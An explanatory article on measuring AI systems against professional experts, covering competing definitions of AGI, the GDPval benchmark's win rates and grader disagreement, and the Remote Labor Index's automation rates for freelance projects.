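# Measuring AI against professional experts, and telling capability jumps from broad competence

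## What it means to match a professional

Comparing AI with professionals means giving an AI system work that qualified people do for pay and judging its results against theirs. For decades researchers instead used board games, puzzles and, more recently, exam questions, which are easy to mark because the answers are already known. But exam scores are a weak guide to how well someone does a job. A law graduate can pass the bar exam and still be years away from running a merger, and there is no obvious reason to expect the gap to be smaller for an AI system.

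The systems being compared with professionals are mostly large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to written requests. An agent is a model that also uses tools, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, and takes many steps towards a goal. Agents can now produce a finished contract or working software, which makes it practical to compare their output with a professional's. Developers cite these comparisons as evidence of progress. Forecasters use them to judge how soon AI might become transformative, which usually means changing society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

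Professional-level work, elite expertise and broad competence are easy to confuse. Professional-level work is as good as one expects from a qualified person paid to do the task. Elite expertise is the performance of the few best people in a field, which is well above professional level. A system with broad competence performs at professional level across many occupations, but may not equal the best people in any of them.

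### Which human?

"Human-level" means very little unless we specify which humans we are comparing the AI with. A novice has a general education but no training in the work. The median professional is better than about half of the people who do the work for a living. An experienced expert is better than most colleagues, perhaps nine in ten. The best in the field are a handful of people whom other experts consult when they are stuck.

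Researchers often express these positions as percentiles, where someone at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group. A system can reach the 99th percentile and still fall well short of elite expertise, because percentiles compress differences at the top. In an occupation with a million members, about 10,000 people are still ahead of that system, and the best of them may be far more skilled than the last.

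A system's percentile depends on the comparison group. Suppose 1,000 adults take a bookkeeping test and ten of them are accountants. A system that beats every layperson but loses to every accountant is at the 99th percentile of adults and the 0th percentile of accountants.

Researchers define the comparison group differently. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means people who are literate and fluent in English. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Both papers come from Google DeepMind, but the later one has a different purpose. It covers ten mental faculties,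 such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, for which a broad sample makes sense. However, a system that scores above the median of that sample could still be very bad at accounting.

### From a task to an occupation

A comparison with a professional should also specify whether it covers a task, a project, a job or an occupation. For an accountant at a small firm, reconciling a client's bank statement with the client's ledger, so that every payment appears in both, is a task. It has clear inputs, and a colleague can check the result quickly. Preparing the year-end accounts is a project, which consists of many such tasks whose results have to fit together. Her job also includes noticing that a payment to a supplier has no invoice, phoning the client to ask why, deciding whether to believe the answer, and taking responsibility if the accounts turn out to be wrong. The occupation includes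 everyone who holds a job of this kind, from bank auditors to the person who keeps a charity's books.

A system that does well on individual tasks may still fail at whole projects. Suppose it gets each task right 95% of the time, and a project has 20 tasks that must all be right. If the errors are independent and nobody catches them, it will get the whole project right only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). The odds are better in real projects, because people check each other's work and some mistakes don't matter, but a long project is still harder to get right than any one of its tasks.

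Going from a project to a job is a different kind of step, because someone who holds a job must answer for errors. That is partly a matter of law and trust. A client can sue an accountant, and a professional body can expel her. An AI system doesn't become accountable in this way by reconciling accounts more accurately. Morris and colleagues deal with this by separating potential from deployment. They argue that showing a system can do the work should be enough to rate it, because legal and social obstacles to using the system are not facts about its ability. That seems right for a definition of capability, but it means that nobody can tell from a high rating how much work will actually move from people to AI.

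Many tests sit near the bottom of this ladder. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, compares individual pieces of work by AI and by professionals, so even a perfect score would be evidence about tasks and only indirectly about jobs.

### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark tests different systems on the same set of tasks and scores them by the same rule. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on those tasks. Without a baseline, a score of 70% is hard to interpret, since people might average 95% or 20%.

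To build a fair baseline, Burnell and colleagues would give a large sample of people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI, then calculate the percentage of them the system outperforms. They would also include a margin of uncertainty, partly because a system can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

Whether a comparison should allow tools depends on what it is meant to measure. If researchers want to measure memory for historical events and the system can search the web, they end up measuring its ability to search. For professional work, it often makes sense to allow tools. Morris and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where a comparison with a driver who has no modern safety aids would be uninformative because real drivers have them. By the same reasoning, an accountant in a baseline study should have her usual software, and arguably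 her usual AI assistant as well.

The harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test or job, and it can greatly change the model's score. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts an agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment where it must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation reported that it scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which discards the model's internal reasoning after every move, and 99.9% in a harness that let it keep that reasoning. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* stresses that the model was the same in both runs. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model with gains from its harness to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.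 They still favour testing the whole system, including the harness, because that is what people will use.

A test is saturated when scores are so close to its maximum that it no longer separates systems. Astra scored 99.9%, which leaves almost no room for a better successor to score higher. Astra also needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels. That is impressive, but it is weak evidence about professional work because nobody solves these games professionally.

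### Definitions of AGI

Much of the public argument about professional-level AI concerns the term artificial general intelligence (AGI). At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Many definitions, tests and thresholds were available, but neither man specified any, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out.

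Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, in an article on military technologies, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can stand in for human intelligence almost anywhere. Later definitions mostly dropped the comparison with the brain and kept the one with human performance. OpenAI's charter, which the evaluation organisation METR dates to 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By this definition, a system has to be broadly capable and work without a person directing each action. The definition doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform, or whether "most" refers to occupations, hours worked or wages paid, which can give different answers.

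Morris and colleagues propose a series of levels instead of a single threshold. They rate systems on performance and generality. A system is narrow if it handles a clearly scoped set of tasks, and general if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They also include a Level 0, below the five levels in the table, for software without AI, such as a calculator.

| Level | Performance required | A narrow system they place there |
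|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | The Go program AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of people | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

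A general system earns a level by reaching the threshold on most cognitive tasks. In a September 2023 rating that is now out of date, the team classed ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI because they were competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks. The team declined to say what share of tasks counts as "most". They expected it to be very high, but probably below 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too.

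The split between narrow and general AI has drawn criticism. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead grades generality in five steps, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains depend on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. The criticism has some merit for professional work, because a system that could do 20 of several hundred occupations would fit neither category well.

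The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a much more demanding definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, so the bar does not rise if later professionals improve. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. For example, if an accountant's reconciliation costs $200, the AI's may cost up to $1,000.

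A footnote in the same publication departs from this careful wording. It describes the event as a system outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That raises the human reference point from the 90th percentile to the best, and it no longer requires success in every occupation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also uses top human experts as its standard and requires AI to match them at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. A commenter on the group's blog fairly objected that it had not defined "virtually", and the same objection applies to nearly every definition here.

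### One system under several definitions

A system might equal the median professional in 40 occupations, beat every professional in one and fail in five. Researchers call this uneven profile jagged. We can keep the arithmetic simple by assuming that these 46 are the only mainly non-physical occupations, that each contributes the same number of tasks, and that the system performs equally well across the tasks within each.

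The system reaches the 50th percentile in 41 of 46 occupations, or 89%. On the scheme of Morris and colleagues, that makes it Competent AGI if "most" is taken in its ordinary sense. But they mention, as an example of a possible rule, requiring at least 90% of the tasks in a benchmark, which the system just misses. It could also fall short if the five failures came from an inability to learn new skills, which they treat as a prerequisite for generality. It is far from Expert AGI because it passes the 90th percentile in only one occupation. There it performs at the Superhuman level, but only as a narrow system.

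Whether the system counts as AGI under OpenAI's charter depends on what "humans" means. If it means adults in general, the system outperforms them in 41 occupations and looks like AGI, provided it can work autonomously and the five failures do not account for most of the economic value. If it means the people who do the work, the system only matches the median in 40 occupations, and the charter requires outperforming them. Morris and colleagues read the charter more strictly still and match it to Exceptional AGI, at the 99th percentile, which the system is not close to reaching.

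*A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, without reference to any profession. The system might not meet this standard, even though no adult could do 41 professions at the median level, because the paper scores cognitive abilities rather than occupations and reserves the name AGI for a score of 100%. If the five failures had a common cause, such as poor memory, the system would fall short. Burnell and colleagues would also look for a weakness in any of their ten faculties, and a count of occupations isn't enough to show whether there is one.

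The system clearly fails the AI Futures Project's test, since it matches the top experts in only one of 46 occupations. It also clearly fails the Forecasting Research Institute's main definition. Even a system at the 95th percentile in 45 of the occupations would not qualify if it failed in the last one. The median expert in the institute's survey gave 2050 as the year when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming that this happens before 2100. Someone could consistently accept that date and expect the imagined system within a few years.

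## AI work compared side by side with a professional's

All of these definitions assume that someone can measure how an AI system's work compares with a professional's. One way, used in OpenAI's GDPval, is to give both the same assignment and ask another professional to pick the better result without knowing which is the AI's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a test can reveal economic potential earlier than statistics on adoption or growth can. Electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, while researchers can test a model as soon as it exists.

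### Choosing the work

The team started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and together make up about three-quarters of it. In each sector they chose the five predominantly digital occupations with the highest total pay, except in retail, where they chose four. Workers in these 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations include software developers, lawyers, accountants, film editors, pharmacists and concierges.

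Patwardhan and colleagues used a broad definition of digital work to choose occupations for GDPval. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label each one as manual or digital. They kept an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the work, giving more weight to frequent and important tasks. Registered nurses passed at 81%. Counter and rental clerks passed at 64%, partly because GPT-4o labelled answering the telephone and advising customers on the care of merchandise as digital. GDPval only includes work that someone can do on a computer, so its results for nurses are about tasks such as preparing documents and schedules, and are little evidence of how well AI could look after patients.

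Professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. They needed at least four years of experience in the occupation and averaged 14. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted only about one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, the finished work the expert produced. Deliverables include sales presentations, accounting spreadsheets, manufacturing diagrams and short videos. The full set has 1,320 tasks, at least 30 per occupation, and each went through at least three human reviews. OpenAI released the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the scores in the paper come from this subset.

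The paper puts the average task at seven hours of expert work, but its figures for the open subset differ. The cost analysis uses 404 minutes (just under seven hours), while a table of task characteristics gives a mean of 9.5 hours. The median of five hours is probably a better guide, because a few very long tasks raise the mean. The longest task takes 100 hours in the subset and 605 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work, in the full set. The experts estimated these times themselves, but reviewers checked them.

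GDPval mostly tests assignments that take half a day to a day. The open subset touches 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O*NET, which is the basis for the claim that it covers most of them, but only 208 of 1,470 narrower tasks, about 14%.

### The scores so far

OpenAI hired more experts from the same occupations to grade the open subset. Each grader sees the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and explains the choice. Each comparison takes more than an hour. In the main experiment, every model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

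In the first results, from September 2025 and now out of date, Claude Opus 4.1, from the AI company Anthropic, did best of the seven models. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues described this as "just over half" in the first version of the paper and later corrected it to "just under half". OpenAI's own GPT-5 reached about 39%, and GPT-4o, which was more than a year older, about 12.5%. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their scores fell steadily as tasks got longer.

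Three months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 70.9% for the new model and called it the company's first to perform at or above a human expert level. That figure includes ties as well as wins. OpenAI also gave the share of outright wins, so we can calculate the shares of ties and losses. GPT-5.2 Pro is a slower version for difficult questions.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties |
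|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% |

More than half of the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 came from ties. The headline score rose by 32 points, but outright wins rose by only 14. Many clear losses may have become too close to call, or graders may have started to use ties more freely. OpenAI doesn't discuss the change. Either way, losses fell from 61% to 29%, a large improvement for models released four months apart.

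In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* reported a score of 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 12 points above GPT-5.2. Some of that gain may come from running GPT-5.4 at a higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2, which let it work longer before answering. In the original paper, raising this setting improved GPT-5's score by up to 6.1 points.

The next gain was much smaller. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored slightly below the standard ones, at 82.0% and 82.3%. The launch tables for both models combine wins and ties, so they don't show how often the AI's work was better than the professional's.

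GDPval is absent from the launch tables for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists seven other results under professional work, including AutomationBench, where Astra scored 41.4%, and internal sets of design and data-science tasks, where it scored 50.0% and 40.9%. OpenAI doesn't explain the omission. A poor result is one possible reason, although the same table shows Astra behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, so the company was willing to publish at least one unflattering comparison. GDPval may also have become less useful for showing progress once scores reached the mid-80s. Patwardhan and colleagues had planned for this, arguing that a win rate has no upper limit because researchers can replace the human deliverables with those of a stronger model. The test would then still be useful for ranking models,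 but it would no longer compare them with professionals.

### What a score of 50% means

If ties are split evenly, a score of 50% means roughly that the AI's work is as likely to win as to lose against one piece of work by one professional. If ties count as wins instead, two equally good competitors who tie 20% of the time each score 60%, because each wins 40%. With GPT-5.2's share of ties, parity is about 60.6%, so its score of 70.9% is about ten points above parity, not 21.

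OpenAI also published a "no ties" score of 61.0% for GPT-5.2, which is probably the fairest number to compare with 50%. It is close to the 60.4% we get by counting each tie as half a win. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, plots the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an option, which avoids some of the confusion.

GDPval's experts are probably better than the median person in their occupation, given how selective the recruitment was, but they are not necessarily among the best. OpenAI calls them "top industry professionals" in its launch text for GPT-5.2, but four years of experience and a strong CV are not enough to establish that. Even an excellent professional also doesn't do her best work every time.

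A model's win rate depends on whether its work is compared with one professional's draft or the best of several. Suppose the quality of a model's work on some task varies exactly as professionals' work does, and a perfect judge always picks the better of two submissions. Against one professional's draft, the model wins half the time. Against the best of five drafts by different professionals, it wins only one time in six, or about 17%, because each of the six drafts is equally likely to be the best. Against the best of *n* drafts, it wins one time in *n* + 1. This holds for any distribution of quality, as long as the drafts are independent and there are no ties. The model could also submit several drafts, but then someone would have to pick the best one.

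For a stronger model, the answer depends on how quality is distributed. If a model beats a single professional 85% of the time, and quality follows a bell curve with the same spread for both, it would beat the best of five professional drafts about 60% of the time and the best of 1,000 about 5% of the time. I would not put much weight on the last figure, since nobody knows whether a bell curve describes the very best legal or engineering work. But the calculation shows that a system can be far better than a typical professional on this kind of test and still lose to elite experts nearly every time.

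An average also hides differences between occupations. A model could score 50% by matching professionals in every occupation, or by winning every comparison in half of them and losing every comparison in the rest. In the 2025 results, the best models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did badly in some other sectors.

### How much the graders disagree

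When two human graders compared the same AI deliverable with a professional's, they agreed 71% of the time. That is not very high, since they would agree 50% of the time by tossing coins, and it affects how we should read the scores.

Suppose that one deliverable in each pair really is better, that graders must choose one, and that every grader picks the better one with the same probability *p*, making mistakes independently. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Setting this equal to 0.71 gives a *p* of about 0.82. Scores would then range from about 18% for a model whose work was always worse to about 82% for one whose work was always better.

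This noise pulls every score towards 50%. For example, a model that was really better in 70% of pairs would score about 63%. Collecting more verdicts makes the score more precise but doesn't remove the pull, because verdicts are still wrong 18% of the time on average. Taking the majority verdict of three graders would reduce the pull, and under the same assumptions a model that was always better would then score about 92%.

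The paper's appendix shows that these assumptions are only roughly right. Graders could declare a tie, and Patwardhan and colleagues count one grader's win and another's tie as half an agreement, so the share of identical verdicts is at most 71%. Graders who chose at random among win, tie and loss would reach 56% on this measure, which makes 71% look a little less impressive.

*p* also varies between comparisons. Graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. A grader's choice may be close to random when two deliverables are nearly equal, but almost all graders will notice when one is clearly better. This is one reason not to treat 82% as a hard ceiling. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored above it, although counting ties also raised their scores.

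The most doubtful assumption is that graders make mistakes independently. Two graders might both admire a well-designed slide deck and miss the same wrong number in it, so they would agree and both be wrong. Some disagreements also reflect preference rather than error. One lawyer may want a short memo and another a thorough one, and there is no fact about which is better.

We can check the amount of disagreement. OpenAI had a second group of experts review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and they preferred the model's work in 23% of their ratings. If graders disagree on 29% of pairs, then in half of those cases, or 14.5% of all pairs, the first grader prefers the professional and the second prefers the model. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so we should expect the second grader to reverse about 24% of the losses (14.5 divided by 61). That is close to the observed 23%, but it doesn't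 tell us whether the graders disagreed because of carelessness or taste.

OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with the human graders 66% of the time. The paper presents this as only five points below the rate at which humans agreed with each other. In the simplified model, though, the automated grader would be wrong about 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a person. It also agreed with people less often when grading work from OpenAI's more capable models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers. It could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access. OpenAI still recommends using human experts as graders.

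### Objections to the design

The most common complaint about GDPval is that the model receives everything it needs in one message and submits its work without asking questions. In a real job, finding out what the client wants can take as long as doing the work. Patwardhan and colleagues accept this, and tested how much it matters by cutting the requests to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find figures in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

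That result supports the objection, but it comes from one experiment with one model that is now old. The team ran it on an earlier version of the open subset, so its win rates don't match the main results. It also doesn't show how a professional would handle the same vague request from a stranger. The original tasks may also be less artificial than critics suppose, since expert graders judged 89% of them well specified by the standards of real work. OpenAI says it is working on more interactive tasks. When it launched Astra, it claimed that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks questions when the answer would change the result, but it published no GDPval score with the claim.

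A second objection is that graders may reward presentation over substance. They often considered structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, and Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout. OpenAI lists this subjectivity among the benchmark's advantages, which is reasonable because clients care how a report looks. But polish can also raise a model's win rate without adding to its knowledge of law or accounting. The team wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work carefully, mostly for formatting faults. The prompt removed stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, and the win rate rose by five percentage points.

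The graders' written explanations support this. Only 2% to 3% of samples from the four models in this analysis were labeled "factual errors", while missing content and broken formatting were more common for most of the models. The models may still have made more factual errors than the labels show, because a grader with an hour or two can see at once that a chart is missing but may not notice a wrong number. For GPT-5, the labels add up to about 18% of samples, but it lost 61%, so many of its losses must have had causes that the categories didn't capture.

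The comparison isn't fully blind. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. OpenAI removed model names from the files but left the content alone, because editing it would have changed the work being tested. It acknowledges that graders may have guessed which deliverables came from an AI. This could bias the scores in either direction, since some professionals will mark down work that looks machine-made and others may be impressed by it. OpenAI could check for this bias by asking graders to guess the author after each verdict.

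Who runs the test also matters. A commentary on the GPT-5.4 launch, *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, remarks that the model ranks highest on benchmarks that OpenAI developed, "as you would expect". A competitor's model came top in the first GDPval results, which is evidence against crude favouritism. A subtler problem is that a company can train its models on the kind of work its benchmark rewards, so the models may improve faster on the benchmark than elsewhere.

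### What a loss costs

A win rate treats all losses alike, which is perhaps the most serious problem for anyone who wants to use the work. A slightly dull report and a dangerous medical recommendation each count as one loss. In the second look at GPT-5's losses, the experts most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 26% of their ratings were "bad", meaning unfit for use, and about 3% were "catastrophic", for example because the work gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

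If these shares hold for all of GPT-5's losses, about 18% of its deliverables were unusable or worse, and just under 2% were catastrophic. We don't know whether professionals do better, because nobody rated the human deliverables in the same way. A paying client mostly needs to know whether the work is good enough to accept, which is closer to what the Remote Labor Index and GDPx are meant to measure.

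Bad work also uses up the time of whoever has to check it. OpenAI's launch text for GPT-5.2 said that the model produced its work at more than 11 times the speed of experts and for less than 1% of the cost. Those figures leave out reviewing and redoing the work. Patwardhan and colleagues had included both in their analysis of GPT-5. In their scenario, an expert asks the model for a draft, spends an average of 109 minutes reviewing it, and does the whole task herself if the draft isn't good enough. With *w* as the win rate, the expected time is:

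model's time + review time + (1 − *w*) × expert's time

The expert takes 404 minutes working alone, and GPT-5 takes about four and a half. If the expert spends 109 minutes reviewing GPT-5's work and redoes the task when that work is unsatisfactory, the process takes about 360 minutes on average, given a win rate of 39%. GPT-5 is 90 times faster than the expert but makes the whole process only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, the process takes longer than the expert working alone. Even a model that instantly produced satisfactory work every time would make the process only 3.7 times faster, because the expert would still have to review the work.

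This calculation somewhat understates the AI's usefulness, because a draft can lose to a professional's and still be usable, and an expert will often fix a flawed draft instead of starting again. Reviewers also get faster with practice. But the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, a limitation stated in the paper. If GPT-5 makes such a mistake in just under 2% of tasks, and each one goes uncaught and costs $50,000, the expected loss is about $900 per task, while paying an expert to do the average task costs $361.

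## AI work judged as a finished paid job

A win rate doesn't measure whether a client can use the work. A floor plan, for example, needs to show every room at the right dimensions, in a file the client's builder can open. If one wall is in the wrong place, the client has to send the plan back or correct it herself, even if it looks better than another architect's. Some researchers have therefore adopted a stricter standard than GDPval's, in which evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the whole deliverable.

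Models at first did far worse when their work was judged as a finished paid job. In 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat the professional in about 39% of GDPval comparisons, but it completed only 1.7% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, released a month after GDPval.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

The index is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) built it from 240 projects, nearly all of which people had already completed. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, video, game development and data analysis, and represent over 6,000 hours of work. The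 median project took 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9 hours, much longer than GDPval's tasks.

The freelancers had done an average of 89 jobs on Upwork. The mean project cost $633, or about $22 an hour, compared with about $54 an hour for the experts in GDPval. Low scores on the index are therefore not the result of comparing AI with elite experts.

Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs physical labour, a team or conversation with the client. They also left out work that takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and, because of concerns about personal information, most legal work. They excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects. Leaving out teamwork and client contact probably makes the score higher than it would be across all remote work, while leaving out writing makes it lower.

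An evaluator reads the brief, looks at the professional's deliverable, and then inspects the AI's. She gives the AI's work one of three grades:

1. It satisfies the brief less well than the professional's work, or is so much worse that a reasonable client would reject it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for grade 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

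Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. They are told to forgive minor flaws if the professional's version has similar ones. The automation rate is the share of projects graded 2 or 3.

This is slightly stricter than asking whether a client would accept the work. A client with a small budget might take a weaker logo for $2 over a better one for $200, but evaluators compare the logos without considering the price. The professional's work passes by definition, so the index has no human baseline in the usual sense. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fail too, and without knowing how often, we can't say what automation rate would match human performance.

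### How far to trust the verdicts

Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, far more than GDPval's graders did. This is weak evidence that they can recognise a success, because almost all projects failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also made two more useful checks. They audited every verdict in the AI's favour, which was feasible because there were few. Two of the researchers also re-examined 50 random comparisons and found no good work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. With only 50 cases, though, they could not rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time.

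The time needed to evaluate AI work may become a bigger problem as the work improves. Evaluators had up to 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average, because many deliverables had obvious faults. An evaluator can notice within seconds that a video lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes, but checking a plausible set of architectural drawings takes much longer. Mazeika and colleagues expected that evaluations would need more time and that evaluators would agree less often.

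### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In the first results, from October 2025, Manus did best of six agents, completing 2.5% of the projects. The table shows how the record has risen since then. Each rate matches a whole number of projects out of 240.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
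| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Sources give the July record as either 16.1% or 15.8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% and explains that evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to Fable 5. The figure fits 35 successes out of 218. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* give 15.8%, which fits 38 out of 240. Evaluators probably judged the other 22 projects later and passed three of them.

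*Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, reports the November record, citing the index's leaderboard of 10 November. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8%, a difference of one project. The sampling error on a score near 40% is about six percentage points either way, so Fable 5.2's lead is too large to be luck, but the order of the next two means very little.

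According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety announced that the score doubles every three months and that AI might soon do all remote work faster and cheaper than people. The doubling time is right for the past 13 months. But, as the Dutch site points out, a percentage can't exceed 100, so the trend has to end. One more doubling would bring the record to about 83%. The record also depends heavily on one model, Fable 5.2, without which it would be 21.3%.

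### How the test conditions changed

Better models explain only part of the rise. At launch, Mazeika and colleagues allowed each agent up to $30 of computing per project, but the average deliverable cost only $2.34. Sessions in one of their harnesses ended after an hour by default. Some agents did better with typed commands than with a graphical desktop. GPT-5, for example, completed 1.7% of projects (four) with commands and 0.8% (two) with a desktop.

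By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, including the 3D program Blender, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. It ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the harnesses that developers use every day. It also added a second agent, a critic, which opened the files and checked them against the brief. The first agent then revised its work until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, because Anthropic charges more for that model.

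The Center for AI Safety says the critic improved results, but it gives no score for an older model in the new setup. That makes it hard to say how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from the models. Comparing the three models it tested in July is safer. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 and two and a half times as many as GPT-5.5, although it had three times their budget.

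Generous conditions are reasonable for finding out what a model can do, but they matter more to a client who wants to save money. The median project in the index cost $200, so an agent that used the whole $150 would save her only $50, before counting the time she spends checking the work.

### Which projects succeed

The successes at launch were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and collecting data. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, produced an interactive data visualisation for the web, a task that suited it because the whole deliverable was code. Other agents made sound effects for a retro video game and separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment.

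Fable 5 still fell short on an engagement ring job in July 2026. The client wanted a 3D model of her existing ring with a differently cut stone, and realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's version looked much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept it.

At launch, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the faults in about 400 evaluations. Poor quality affected 45.6% of deliverables, missing or incomplete parts 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one fault. In a typical inconsistency, a house looked different from one view to the next. Many agents also failed to detect their own mistakes, especially when checking the work required viewing a 3D model or playing a game.

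The successful projects were also cheap. Manus's six made up 2.5% of the projects in the index but only 1.2% of its total value, at $1,720. This may no longer be true of newer models. The Center for AI Safety found in July that success rates did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything rose slightly, whereas the 2025 models in GDPval did worse on longer tasks. A time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, would therefore be a poor summary of ability here. Agents could finish some digital art and coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they failed at music transcription, which a skilled musician can do quickly.

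Nobody has published a similar analysis of the 99 projects that Fable 5.2 completed. Welingelichte Kringen lists audio, images, reports and data collection as AI's strengths, but its list comes from Scale Labs' analysis at launch. That analysis covered only six successes, too few to show much about what the next 93 had in common.

### An AI judge is too generous

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The team adjusted the judge's threshold until it passed about as many deliverables from four earlier systems as human evaluators had, roughly 3%. Then they tried it on two newer models.

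| Model | Human evaluators | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

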